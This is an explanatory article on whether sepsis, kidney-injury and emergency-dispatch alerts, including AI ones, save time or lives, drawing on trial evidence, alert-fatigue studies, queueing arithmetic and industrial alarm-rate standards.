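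AI agents that answer non-emergency lines could help more indirectly, by freeing staff for 911 calls. Snohomish and Kitsap counties, near Seattle, have recently introduced them, and GeekWire reports a similar system in Washington's Tri-Cities area. Aurelian, which makes the Snohomish agent, says its ability to rank calls by urgency is a game changer. In *Snohomish 911 now using AI to field calls*, the company also says that non-emergency waits across the country can often last up to 40 minutes, and describes a salon owner who gave up on the non-emergency line and called 911. If many people do that, shorter non-emergency waits would also reduce the number of 911 calls.

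Seattle's waits are much shorter, averaging four minutes on its non-emergency line in 2025, down from eight in 2024, according to the Seattle CARE Department's *911 Communications Center*. The centre received about 484 non-emergency calls and 1,852 emergency calls a day. Its staff already give 911 calls priority, so an AI agent would help emergency callers mainly when call-takers who could otherwise answer were already on non-emergency calls. The agent would also have to recognise the occasional emergency on the non-emergency line and pass it on quickly.

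### Call-answering standards

In 2020, the National Emergency Number Association set a US standard of answering 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and 95% within 20. Type Investigations requested records from more than 100 centres in and around the largest US cities. Of the 68 that supplied them, nearly half missed the standard in 2025. Los Angeles police answered 64% of their calls within 15 seconds, and more than 500,000 callers waited at least 40 seconds. Understaffing is a major cause. Oakland, California, raised the share of calls it answered within 15 seconds from 42% in 2023 to 71% in 2025, partly by changing how it recruits and hires.

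Seattle answered 94% of its 911 calls within 15 seconds in 2025. The 15-second standard measures only the time until someone picks up, so a call can meet it even if the caller then waits ten hours for an ambulance.

Pressure to answer quickly can also make the rest of the call worse. Norway requires its medical dispatch centres to answer 90% of emergency calls within 10 seconds. In *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, dispatchers said that this rule and their high workload made them feel compelled to keep calls short, which left less time to ask about medical history and medication. An earlier study in Oslo found that dispatchers spent a median of 55 seconds assessing patients whose strokes they failed to identify. An aid that saved a minute elsewhere in the call could give dispatchers time for those questions, but a centre that judged the aid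 only by call length would consider it a failure because the call would be no shorter.

More centres will soon have to make such judgments. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed said AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

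## Hospital alerts for sepsis and kidney injury

Hospitals have tested alerts in many more randomised trials than dispatch centres have, often for two conditions that staff tend to notice late. Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Acute kidney injury is an abrupt fall in the kidneys' ability to filter the blood. It has no symptoms of its own, so staff usually detect it through blood tests that show a rise in creatinine, a waste product. An alert helps if it leads staff to act sooner and if acting sooner is good for the patient. In some trials, staff acted sooner but patients did not benefit.

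Alerts reach staff in several ways. A pop-up interrupts whoever opens the patient's record, while a flag on a patient list is less disruptive but easy to overlook. Some hospitals instead have a nurse monitor the scores remotely and phone the ward about patients who seem to need attention. This spares bedside staff much of the work of checking alerts, but it delays the warning until the nurse has reviewed the patient's case.

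### Recent sepsis trials

A machine-learning alert did not speed up treatment in four children's emergency departments, according to *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025). The departments switched it on one after another in random order (a stepped-wedge design). The model used children's records at arrival and two hours later to identify those who were not yet in shock but were likely to develop it. The analysis covered 1,331 visits in which staff were concerned about sepsis. With the alert in use, 39.0% of the children received antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of suspicion, compared with 38.9% without it.

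That measure could miss a real gain, because it counts time only from when staff suspect sepsis. If the alert made a doctor suspicious half an hour sooner and treatment followed at the usual pace, the child would be better off but the measure would not change. Fewer cases of shock would have suggested such a gain. The trial found no reduction, but its estimate was very imprecise (adjusted odds ratio 1.12, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 2.46). Staff called the alert valuable and unobtrusive, and the departments were still using it six months later, so staff approval is evidently a poor guide to whether an alert saves time.

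*The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven randomised trials with 3,409 adult sepsis patients. In the four trials that reported timing, patients received antibiotics about five minutes sooner with alerts (confidence interval: 26 minutes sooner to 17 minutes later). The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but this could easily have been chance. Ein Alshaeba and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend screening, although the main international guideline strongly recommends it.

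An earlier meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, estimated that alerts reduced the risk of death by 29%, and by more when they used machine learning. However, 30 of its 36 studies were not randomised, and it used their results as the starting assumption when interpreting the randomised trials. Hospitals often introduce an alert together with training and a wider effort to improve sepsis care, so a before-and-after study can easily attribute all of the improvement to the alert.

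*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes two randomised trials in which patients got antibiotics sooner. In an emergency department with 598 sepsis patients, a warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time from arrival to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert cut that time from 50 minutes to 46 and raised the share of patients treated within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The Thai hospital already treated patients quickly, so the alert could save much less time.

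### What an hour of delay costs

How much five minutes matter, or 42, depends on how quickly untreated sepsis kills, and estimates differ widely. Kumar and colleagues (2006) studied patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure had fallen dangerously low. Survival fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points for each hour without effective antibiotics over the first six hours. Seymour and colleagues (2017) studied 49,331 patients in New York State and found that each hour's delay raised the odds of death by only 4%. Liu and colleagues (2017) found a 9% increase in California.

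If a patient has a 20% chance of dying, a 4% rise in the odds for each hour of delay adds about 0.6 percentage points to that risk. At that rate, treating patients five minutes sooner would save one in 2,000, compared with one in 160 at Kumar's rate.

Part of the gap comes from how sick the patients were. Liu and colleagues estimated that each hour of delay lowered survival by 1.8 percentage points in septic shock but only 0.3 in the mildest cases. The rest of the dispute is about bias, since all three studies only observed when doctors gave antibiotics. Doctors treat the most obviously ill people first, and many of them die anyway, which makes delay look less harmful than it is. Patients with vague symptoms often get antibiotics late and may do badly for other reasons, which biases the estimates in the other direction.

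Alam and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by running a randomised trial. Dutch ambulance crews gave antibiotics to one group of patients with suspected sepsis, about an hour and a half before the other group received them in hospital. In both groups, 8% died within 28 days. Few of these patients were in shock, so the trial does not contradict Kumar's result. But it suggests that for most patients with suspected sepsis, an alert that saves a few minutes will prevent very few deaths.

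### The SCREEN trial

A much larger trial, published too late for the 2025 meta-analysis, did report fewer deaths. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple alert on 60,055 patients in 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals. The alert went off when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. It ran silently on every ward at first, then became visible on five wards at a time, in random order. The visible alert went to both the patient's nurse and doctor, and the hospitals trained them to respond and expected them to acknowledge it, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

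The table combines results from Arabi and colleagues with figures from Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises trials. The first two rows cover only patients who triggered an alert.

| | Alert visible | Alert hidden | Adjusted risk or odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% | 1.30 |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% | 2.17 |
| Died in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 |
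| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 |
| Emergency resuscitation call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 |
| New dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 |

Staff clearly acted on the alerts. In the third row, the death rates are almost equal but the adjusted risk is 15% lower, which is odd. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* objects that the benefit appears only after adjustment and is tiny in absolute terms.

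Results from a stepped-wedge trial need adjustment because most patients without the alert come early and most patients with it come late. Suppose the underlying death rate rises from 2.8% in the first half of a trial to 3.9% in the second, as it might in a pandemic. Three-quarters of the unscreened patients come in the first half, and three-quarters of the screened patients come in the second. If screening prevents 15% of deaths, both groups will have a death rate of about 3.1%, and the crude figures will hide the benefit. The accuracy of the adjusted figure depends on how well the model accounts for changes in the patient population, which were large during SCREEN.

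The reported benefit is also surprisingly large given how few extra treatments patients received. It was one death avoided for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 deaths. Compared with the rates under hidden alerts, about 330 more patients received fluids within 12 hours, and about 370 more started new antibiotics at some point on the ward. Some other patients may have received the same treatment sooner, which these counts would miss, but the true effect is probably smaller than 15%.

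The last rows of the table may show some harms from the alerts. Antibiotics can cause *C. difficile*, a bowel infection, so faster and wider treatment can harm patients who did not need it. The rise in resuscitation calls is harder to interpret, because staff watching a patient closely may call for help more readily.

### TREWS and the quickly confirmed alerts

Some of the most cited results in favour of sepsis alerts come from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning system from Johns Hopkins. It replaced a rule-based pop-up at one of its hospitals, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. When TREWS flags a patient, a clinician can confirm that the patient seems to have sepsis or dismiss the alert. Adams and colleagues (2022) followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed the 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before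 anyone gave antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed within three hours had an adjusted risk of death 3.3 percentage points lower than those whose alert was not (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

This comparison includes only patients who had an alert, so it doesn't measure what happens without one. It compares patients by how their clinicians responded, and *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* points out that nobody randomised the response. This could mislead. Suppose 100 patients have textbook sepsis and 10% of them will die, while another 100 have a confusing mixture of symptoms and 20% will die. Clinicians quickly confirm 80 of the clear alerts and 40 of the confusing ones. Mortality will be 13.3% among the quickly confirmed patients and 17.5% among the others, a gap of 4.2 points, even if speed makes no difference.

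Adams and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between patients, but the records may not show how confusing a case looked at the bedside or how busy the ward was. A patient who died soon after the alert may also count as unconfirmed because nobody had time to respond. The bias could also go in the opposite direction if clinicians confirmed the sickest patients' alerts first.

In a companion study, Henry and colleagues (2022) found that the median time to an antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when someone confirmed the alert within three hours. That would lower mortality by about one point at the New York rate and about two at the Californian rate. By this rough estimate, some of the 3.3 points probably came from differences between the patients or from other parts of their care. Showing the alerts for some patients and hiding them for others at random, as in Copenhagen, would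 resolve much of the uncertainty about the alerts' effect.

A newer study from South Korea has a similar gap in its evidence. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) followed a staggered introduction of AI alerts on general wards. Among patients with sepsis, 6.7% died with the system in use and 9.8% without it. Among all patients with alerts, doctors stepped up antibiotics 2.6 hours sooner, but the interval around that estimate ran from about 11 hours sooner to 5 hours later. The lower mortality is encouraging, but the study provides little evidence on whether faster antibiotics were the reason.

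### Kidney injury alerts

Machine learning can warn of kidney injury before creatinine rises, which should leave more time to prevent it. In a University of Chicago trial published in July 2026, a high risk score triggered a bedside visit from a kidney specialist, who reviewed the patient's fluids, drug doses and other care. The visits did not prevent rises in creatinine, according to ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial*. The trial had only 180 patients, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Jay Koyner, one of the investigators, told Pharmacy Times (2026) that future studies need to establish which changes to medication help.

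The most worrying result comes from an older and much simpler alert. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island between March 2018 and December 2019. Each patient's creatinine had risen by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times its lowest level of the past week. For half of the patients, a pop-up appeared whenever anyone who could order treatment opened the record. It had an option to add kidney injury to the patient's problem list and a link to a set of tests. Once someone agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the pop-up stopped appearing to that person for 48 hours. For the other half, the software recorded the alert without showing it.

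The pop-ups changed care slightly. Within 24 hours, 38.4% of patients in the alert group had an order for a fluid drip, compared with 34.8% in the group without alerts, and 17.0% had a urine test, compared with 14.9%. Doctors were no more likely to consult a kidney specialist. The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days, and it occurred in 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% without (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). Death rates were equal overall, but results differed between hospitals.

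| Deaths within 14 days | Alert | Usual care | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) | 0.89 |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 |
| All six | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) | 1.00 |

The confidence interval for the relative risk of death at the non-teaching hospitals, 1.22 to 2.72, excludes 1, which would mean no effect. Adjusting for the patients' condition at the start lowered the relative risk only to 1.58. The death rate among patients with kidney injury at those hospitals was also 8.6% two years before the trial, so the usual-care group's rate was not unusually low.

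Wilson and colleagues looked for a cause but did not find one. They suspected that extra fluids had overloaded patients, but accounting for fluids did not change the result. Neither did accounting for drugs, specialist consultations, the type of clinician who received the alert, or the number of other alerts. Their remaining explanations were ones they could not test. The alerts might have distracted staff from more important care, or pushed them to act when no action was needed. Larger hospitals might also have had safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that caught the resulting mistakes.

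The distraction theory is the most relevant to the question of time, but clinicians seem to have spent too little time on the pop-up for it to explain the deaths. The alert reached a median of seven clinicians per patient. If each spent ten seconds on it and answered it the first time, it took a little over a minute of staff time per patient every two days. An interruption can do more harm than its length suggests if someone forgets what they were doing, but it would take a great many such lapses to nearly double the death rate.

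The extra deaths are more likely to be due to chance than the P value of .003 suggests. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. The deaths also rose without a matching rise in dialysis or worsening kidney injury, which we would expect to see if the alert harmed patients by changing how doctors treated their kidneys. Wilson and colleagues called the finding hypothesis-generating. It is still a good reason to test an alert before installing it everywhere, especially since they ran the trial without patients' consent on the assumption that the alert carried minimal risk.

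Later trials gave clinicians more specific advice. In *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (2024), the alert went to a doctor and a pharmacist, who reviewed the case and sent recommendations to the treating team. This spared the treating team most of the checking. Among the 4,003 patients, 19.8% of those whose teams received recommendations got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 18.4% of the others. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports on a trial with more than 5,000 patients in which doctors were alerted when a patient was taking a drug that could harm the kidneys. Doctors stopped more of these drugs, and one subgroup of patients did better.

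*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found less worsening of kidney injury with alerts across 13 studies, but no reduction in deaths. Doctors have no proven general treatment for the condition, so recognising it a few hours sooner may help little unless they can stop or correct something specific, such as a harmful drug.

### What the faster alerts had in common

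An alert can save time only if it comes before the clinician suspects the condition, and many sepsis alerts do not. In *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians*, a conference abstract, 22% of 7,084 emergency patients had already been prescribed antibiotics when the alert went off. The alert did not lead doctors to order antibiotics sooner. Some doctors treating the other 78% had probably also begun to suspect sepsis before the alert, even though they had not yet ordered antibiotics.

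Ordinary accuracy figures can hide this problem. The Epic Sepsis Model, an older system that many US hospitals installed, reportedly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, that fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. These figures are probably the chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without it, and if so, 53% is barely better than chance. The model had learned to detect the doctors' suspicion, much as the Copenhagen model depended on answers that dispatchers had already heard. Current models may do far better, but their developers should report accuracy on similarly early data.

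Designers can also leave out the obvious cases. At the University of California San Diego, the team behind one machine-learning alert chose not to focus on patients who arrive with a fever, a racing pulse and low blood pressure, because staff already recognise sepsis in them. Gabriel Wardi, an emergency physician there, told Brooks that the tool sends its warning straight to the nurse. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after the hospital introduced the tool, though this was a before-and-after comparison.

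Who receives an alert also seems to matter. In the 598-patient trial, the message associated with faster antibiotics went to a pharmacist, whose job includes getting drugs to patients. SCREEN's alerts went to the patient's nurse and doctor, who had to acknowledge them. Wilson's pop-up appeared to anyone who opened the record and could order treatment, so each of seven clinicians could reasonably assume another would deal with it.

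Alerts also help more when they ask for a particular action while there is still time to take it. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (Leisman, Deng and colleagues, 2024), software paged clinicians in alternate weeks when a patient was at risk of missing a three-hour deadline for a standard set of sepsis treatments and tests. Clinicians ordered everything required for 29.6% of patients in weeks with pages and 21.1% in weeks without, but mortality was almost the same (8.4% and 8.3%). General teaching material did much worse. In *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention*, staff opened a short lesson attached to a sepsis alert only 30 times in more than 30,000 alerts, and patients did not get antibiotics any sooner.

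These trials also differed in their patients, staff and usual speed of treatment, so comparing them cannot show how much each feature contributed. Columbia University's *Sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients* tests the choice of recipient directly. This randomised trial, now listed as completed, sends alerts to nurses, prescribing clinicians or both, and measures the time to treatment. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *UMMS Sepsis Early Prediction Score (SEPSys) and RESCUE Score Combined Clinical Trial* tests a score that predicts sepsis over the next four hours. It is a larger stepped-wedge trial, with a planned 150,000 patients and a start date of February 2026.

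## Alerts and waiting times in a surge

Most trials of hospital alerts report averages over months or years, which can hide what happens in the few weeks when a hospital is under the most strain, such as during the first wave of COVID-19. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused its Epic Sepsis Model alerts because nurses reported that there were too many.

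### Sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

To check the nurses' reports against data, Wong, Cao and colleagues counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021). They lined up the hospitals' records by the date of the first COVID-19 case, used the same alert threshold everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

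| Week | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but 43% more alerts. Alerts per patient rose partly because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer of the healthier patients. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the earlier 953 alerts a day would have come from 14% of those who remained. The actual share was 21% because there were also 410 more alerts a day, presumably for people seriously ill with COVID-19.

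A sepsis model trained on ordinary patients can easily produce many more alerts during a surge. The original Epic model used regression to turn a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, and it sent an alert when the score passed a fixed threshold. A threshold that produces a tolerable number of alerts on an ordinary ward will produce many more when half the patients have a fever and are struggling to breathe. Some of those alerts are correct, since severe COVID-19 can itself cause organ failure. Others appear because signs that used to indicate bacterial sepsis now indicate a virus. Researchers call this dataset shift: a model performs worse because its patients no longer resemble those it learned from.

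Wong and colleagues did not check how many alerts were correct, so we can't use their figures to separate the two causes. They point out that even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infections.

One nurse's five patients would have produced about one alert every two days before the pandemic and one a day at the three-week mark, not counting repeat alerts for the same patient on the same day. A sepsis alert can lead to a fresh examination, blood tests and a call to a doctor, which probably took far more time than reading the pop-up.

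In 2022, Epic released a second version of the model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. It was more accurate than the original at all four health systems and, unlike the original, stayed fairly accurate on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis. But staff would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

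The University of Michigan needed a score threshold of 14 to detect 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. The same score can therefore mean very different things in different groups of patients, even after local tuning. If a hospital's patients change within three weeks, its old threshold may no longer suit them, and somebody has to notice and have the authority to change it or pause the alerts.

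Simple counts can help identify malfunctioning alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an institution where 11 of about 1,500 kinds of pop-up accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Three of the 11 had increased sharply during the six months of data.

### Overrides and alert fatigue

Clinicians often override alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of alerts that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug, and found override rates from 46% to 96%. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of sepsis alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

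A doctor who overrides a useless alert is doing the right thing, so such figures don't prove alert fatigue, though people often cite them as proof. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) lists duplicate messages, known exceptions and bad timing among the good reasons for an override. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Allergy alerts were mostly safe to override, often because the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction. Overrides of alerts about patients' kidneys were appropriate much less often, with rates ranging from 27% to 88%. All five studies that looked for harm linked inappropriate overrides to more of it.

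Closing an alert usually takes a few seconds. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. The median time was 2.4 seconds for inpatient alerts and 3.6 seconds for outpatient ones. Alerts about patient safety stayed open longer (5.2 seconds), as did inpatient alerts that required a typed reply or a choice from a menu (7.1 seconds). The median clinician spent 49 seconds a month on inpatient alerts and 28 seconds on outpatient ones.

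The load varied widely around these averages. The 5% of clinicians with the most alerts received 41% of the total and spent about 13 minutes a month on them. Elias and colleagues left out nurses and drug-interaction alerts, and they did not measure how long clinicians took to resume their work after an alert. They suspect that the interruptions cause more fatigue than the time spent on the alerts does.

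Clinicians closed two-thirds of inpatient alerts in under three seconds. Speed alone can't show whether they were careless, because people can recognise a familiar message in that time, though it may be too short to read an unfamiliar one. Postponing an alert doesn't necessarily save time either. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (2023) found that postponing a pop-up took clinicians as long overall as completing it, partly because it came back.

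The most cited evidence that people respond less often to alerts as they receive more of them comes from Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who received 1.27 million reminders about matters such as vaccines and screening tests over three and a half years. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year.

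Much of that 30% fall could occur without any fatigue. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and accepted 19% of them, about 0.6 per visit. If clinicians only have time to act on 0.6 reminders per visit, however many appear, one more reminder would lower the acceptance rate by 24%, which is within Ancker and colleagues' confidence interval of 18% to 40%. Their study also compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have received less useful ones.

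Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians with more patients or visits per year accepted fewer alerts. This is weak evidence about a surge, because yearly totals do not show how busy a clinician was in a particular hour, and the study had no data on time pressure. They also found no steady decline in response to most new reminders over the months, though other studies have found one. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025), 44 doctors in Taiwan accepted 72% of a new system's prescription alerts at first and 51% later in the year, when the rate levelled off. Each doctor received only about four alerts a week, so they had probably learned which ones to ignore rather than become overwhelmed.

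The best evidence about busy hours comes from three Swedish emergency departments. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from bedside monitors, which go off when a vital sign crosses a fixed limit or a sensor comes loose. In the two larger departments, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. Staff confirmed the most serious alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less serious clinical alarms after a median of 132 seconds. In an hour with 100 extra alarms, the median time to confirm rose by about 21 seconds for the less serious alarms but by less than one second for the most serious.

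This looks more like triage than general fatigue. Staff let the minor alarms wait when they were busy and kept responding quickly to the dangerous ones. However, Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were true, and a minor alarm could be the first sign that a patient was getting worse. One nurse they interviewed compared the alarms to the boy who cried wolf. Doctors also seem to distinguish between prescription alerts, though only a little. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill emergency patients and 69% for the least ill.

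To establish fatigue, a study has to show that people miss more of the *useful* alerts when they receive more useless ones. Few studies do this. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which experts reviewed overridden warnings about the blood thinner warfarin and identified the inappropriate overrides. The only factor associated with these was the number of non-critical alerts on the screen at the same time. This is evidence of fatigue, or at least of clutter, and it supports removing useless alerts even if each takes only two seconds to dismiss.

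Some staff stop paying attention to alerts altogether. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. The effects were mostly negative in 30 of them, and some hospitals had switched alarms off to spare their nurses. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) felt no fatigue because the alerts were so poor: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". In a survey that measured only fatigue, this clinician's answer would look like a success even though the alerts were not being used.

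### Why ten seconds can become minutes

A few seconds per alert matter more when other people are waiting. The standard way to estimate the effect is a queueing model called Erlang C. Its inputs are the number of call-takers, *N*, and the load, *a*, which is the number of calls arriving per second times the average call length in seconds. The load equals the average number of call-takers who are busy, so *N* − *a* is the average number who are free.

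Mean wait = *C* × average call length ÷ (*N* − *a*)

Here *C* is the probability that a caller has to wait at all:

*C* = *T* ÷ (*S* + *T*)

*T* = (*a*^*N* ÷ *N*!) × *N* ÷ (*N* − *a*)

*S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*N*−1)/(*N*−1)!

The table shows how an aid that adds ten seconds to each call, or saves ten, would affect a centre with ten call-takers and calls that last 120 seconds on average. The US standard for the last column is 90%.

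| Calls per minute | Average call | Call-takers free, on average | Mean wait | Slowest 5% wait at least | Answered within 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 s | 4 | 3 s | 21 s | 94% |
| 3 | 130 s (aid adds 10 s) | 3.5 | 6 s | 42 s | just under 90% |
| 4.5 | 120 s | 1 | 80 s | 5 min | 41% |
| 4.5 | 130 s (aid adds 10 s) | 0.25 | 470 s | 25 min | 12% |
| 4.5 | 110 s (aid saves 10 s) | 1.75 | 29 s | 2.3 min | 63% |

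At 3 calls a minute, the extra ten seconds per call take up half of one call-taker's time. Callers hardly notice, because four call-takers were free on average before the change. At 4.5 calls a minute, only one was free on average, and the extra time takes up three-quarters of that spare capacity. The mean wait rises from 80 seconds to nearly eight minutes. An eleventh call-taker would bring it down to about 64 seconds, so a busy centre that wanted this aid would need to hire more staff.

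By the same arithmetic, an aid that saves ten seconds per call at the busy time cuts the mean wait by 51 seconds, about five times the saving on the call itself. A trial that timed only the calls would miss most of this benefit.

Near full load, each extra second on a call also adds more waiting for other callers than for the person on the line. At 3 calls a minute, it adds about 0.2 seconds to other callers' total waiting time, and at 4.5 it adds about nine. The hypothetical cardiac arrest detector described earlier required about 65 seconds of checking for each arrest it found. At 4.5 calls a minute, that checking would add about ten minutes to other callers' total waiting time. This might still be worthwhile for a cardiac arrest, but probably not for a prompt about a minor condition. Dispatchers who dismiss doubtful prompts faster when the queue is long may therefore be making a sensible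 choice.

An aid can also get slower in a surge if it raises more alerts. Suppose each alert takes 50 seconds to check and appears on 10% of calls. That adds five seconds to the average call, and at 4.5 calls a minute the mean wait is about 157 seconds. If the alert rate doubles to 20%, as it roughly did with the Epic model, the aid adds ten seconds and the mean wait is back at 470 seconds. A test on ordinary days would have found only the five-second delay. The risk may be greater with newer aids. Modi (2026) argues in *When AI Becomes Extra Work* that AI often produces more alerts than older rules because it keeps updating its predictions.

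The model assumes that calls arrive at random and independently of each other, at a constant average rate. It also assumes that call lengths vary widely, following an exponential distribution, that nobody hangs up, and that call-takers answer calls in the order they arrive. Real emergencies break these assumptions. Twenty drivers may report the same crash at once, which lengthens the queue, while callers who give up shorten it. More uniform call lengths would also shorten the waits.

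The waits in the table are also steady-state averages, which a queue reaches only if the load continues long enough. Close to full load, this takes many hours, so a one-hour surge at 4.5 calls a minute would end well before the mean wait got near 470 seconds. If calls arrive faster than staff can answer them, there is no steady state and the queue grows until the surge ends.

Suppose 6 calls a minute arrive for half an hour, and then the rate drops back to 3. Ten call-takers can handle 5 calls a minute if each call lasts 120 seconds. If they are all busy at the start but nobody is waiting, and we ignore random variation, the queue reaches 30 calls and the last person to join it waits six minutes. An aid that adds ten seconds to each call raises that wait to nine minutes, and one that saves ten seconds cuts it to three. After the surge, the queue takes 15 minutes to clear without an aid, 26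 with the slow aid and 7 with the fast one. Three minutes is a long time for someone whose heart has stopped, even though the aid changes the wait much less here than in the steady-state example.

### Limits on alarm rates

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have had numerical targets for alarms for decades. The best-known guide is EEMUA 191, first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association. According to the automation company ABB, it recommends an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) explains that it builds on EEMUA 191 and other guides. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws on both documents to define an alarm flood as alarms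 arriving faster than an operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

Actual plants have often been nowhere near the targets. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives these figures:

| | EEMUA target | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
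| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

Users of alarm systems wrote EEMUA 191 with input from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, according to Wilde Analysis' *EEMUA Publications*. Emerson, which sells control systems, says the numbers in EEMUA 191 and later standards come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees, and that the standards treat 12 new alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. These numbers are informed judgments rather than measured limits of human attention, so a hospital shouldn't assume that 12 an hour is safe for its nurses or that 15 is dangerous.

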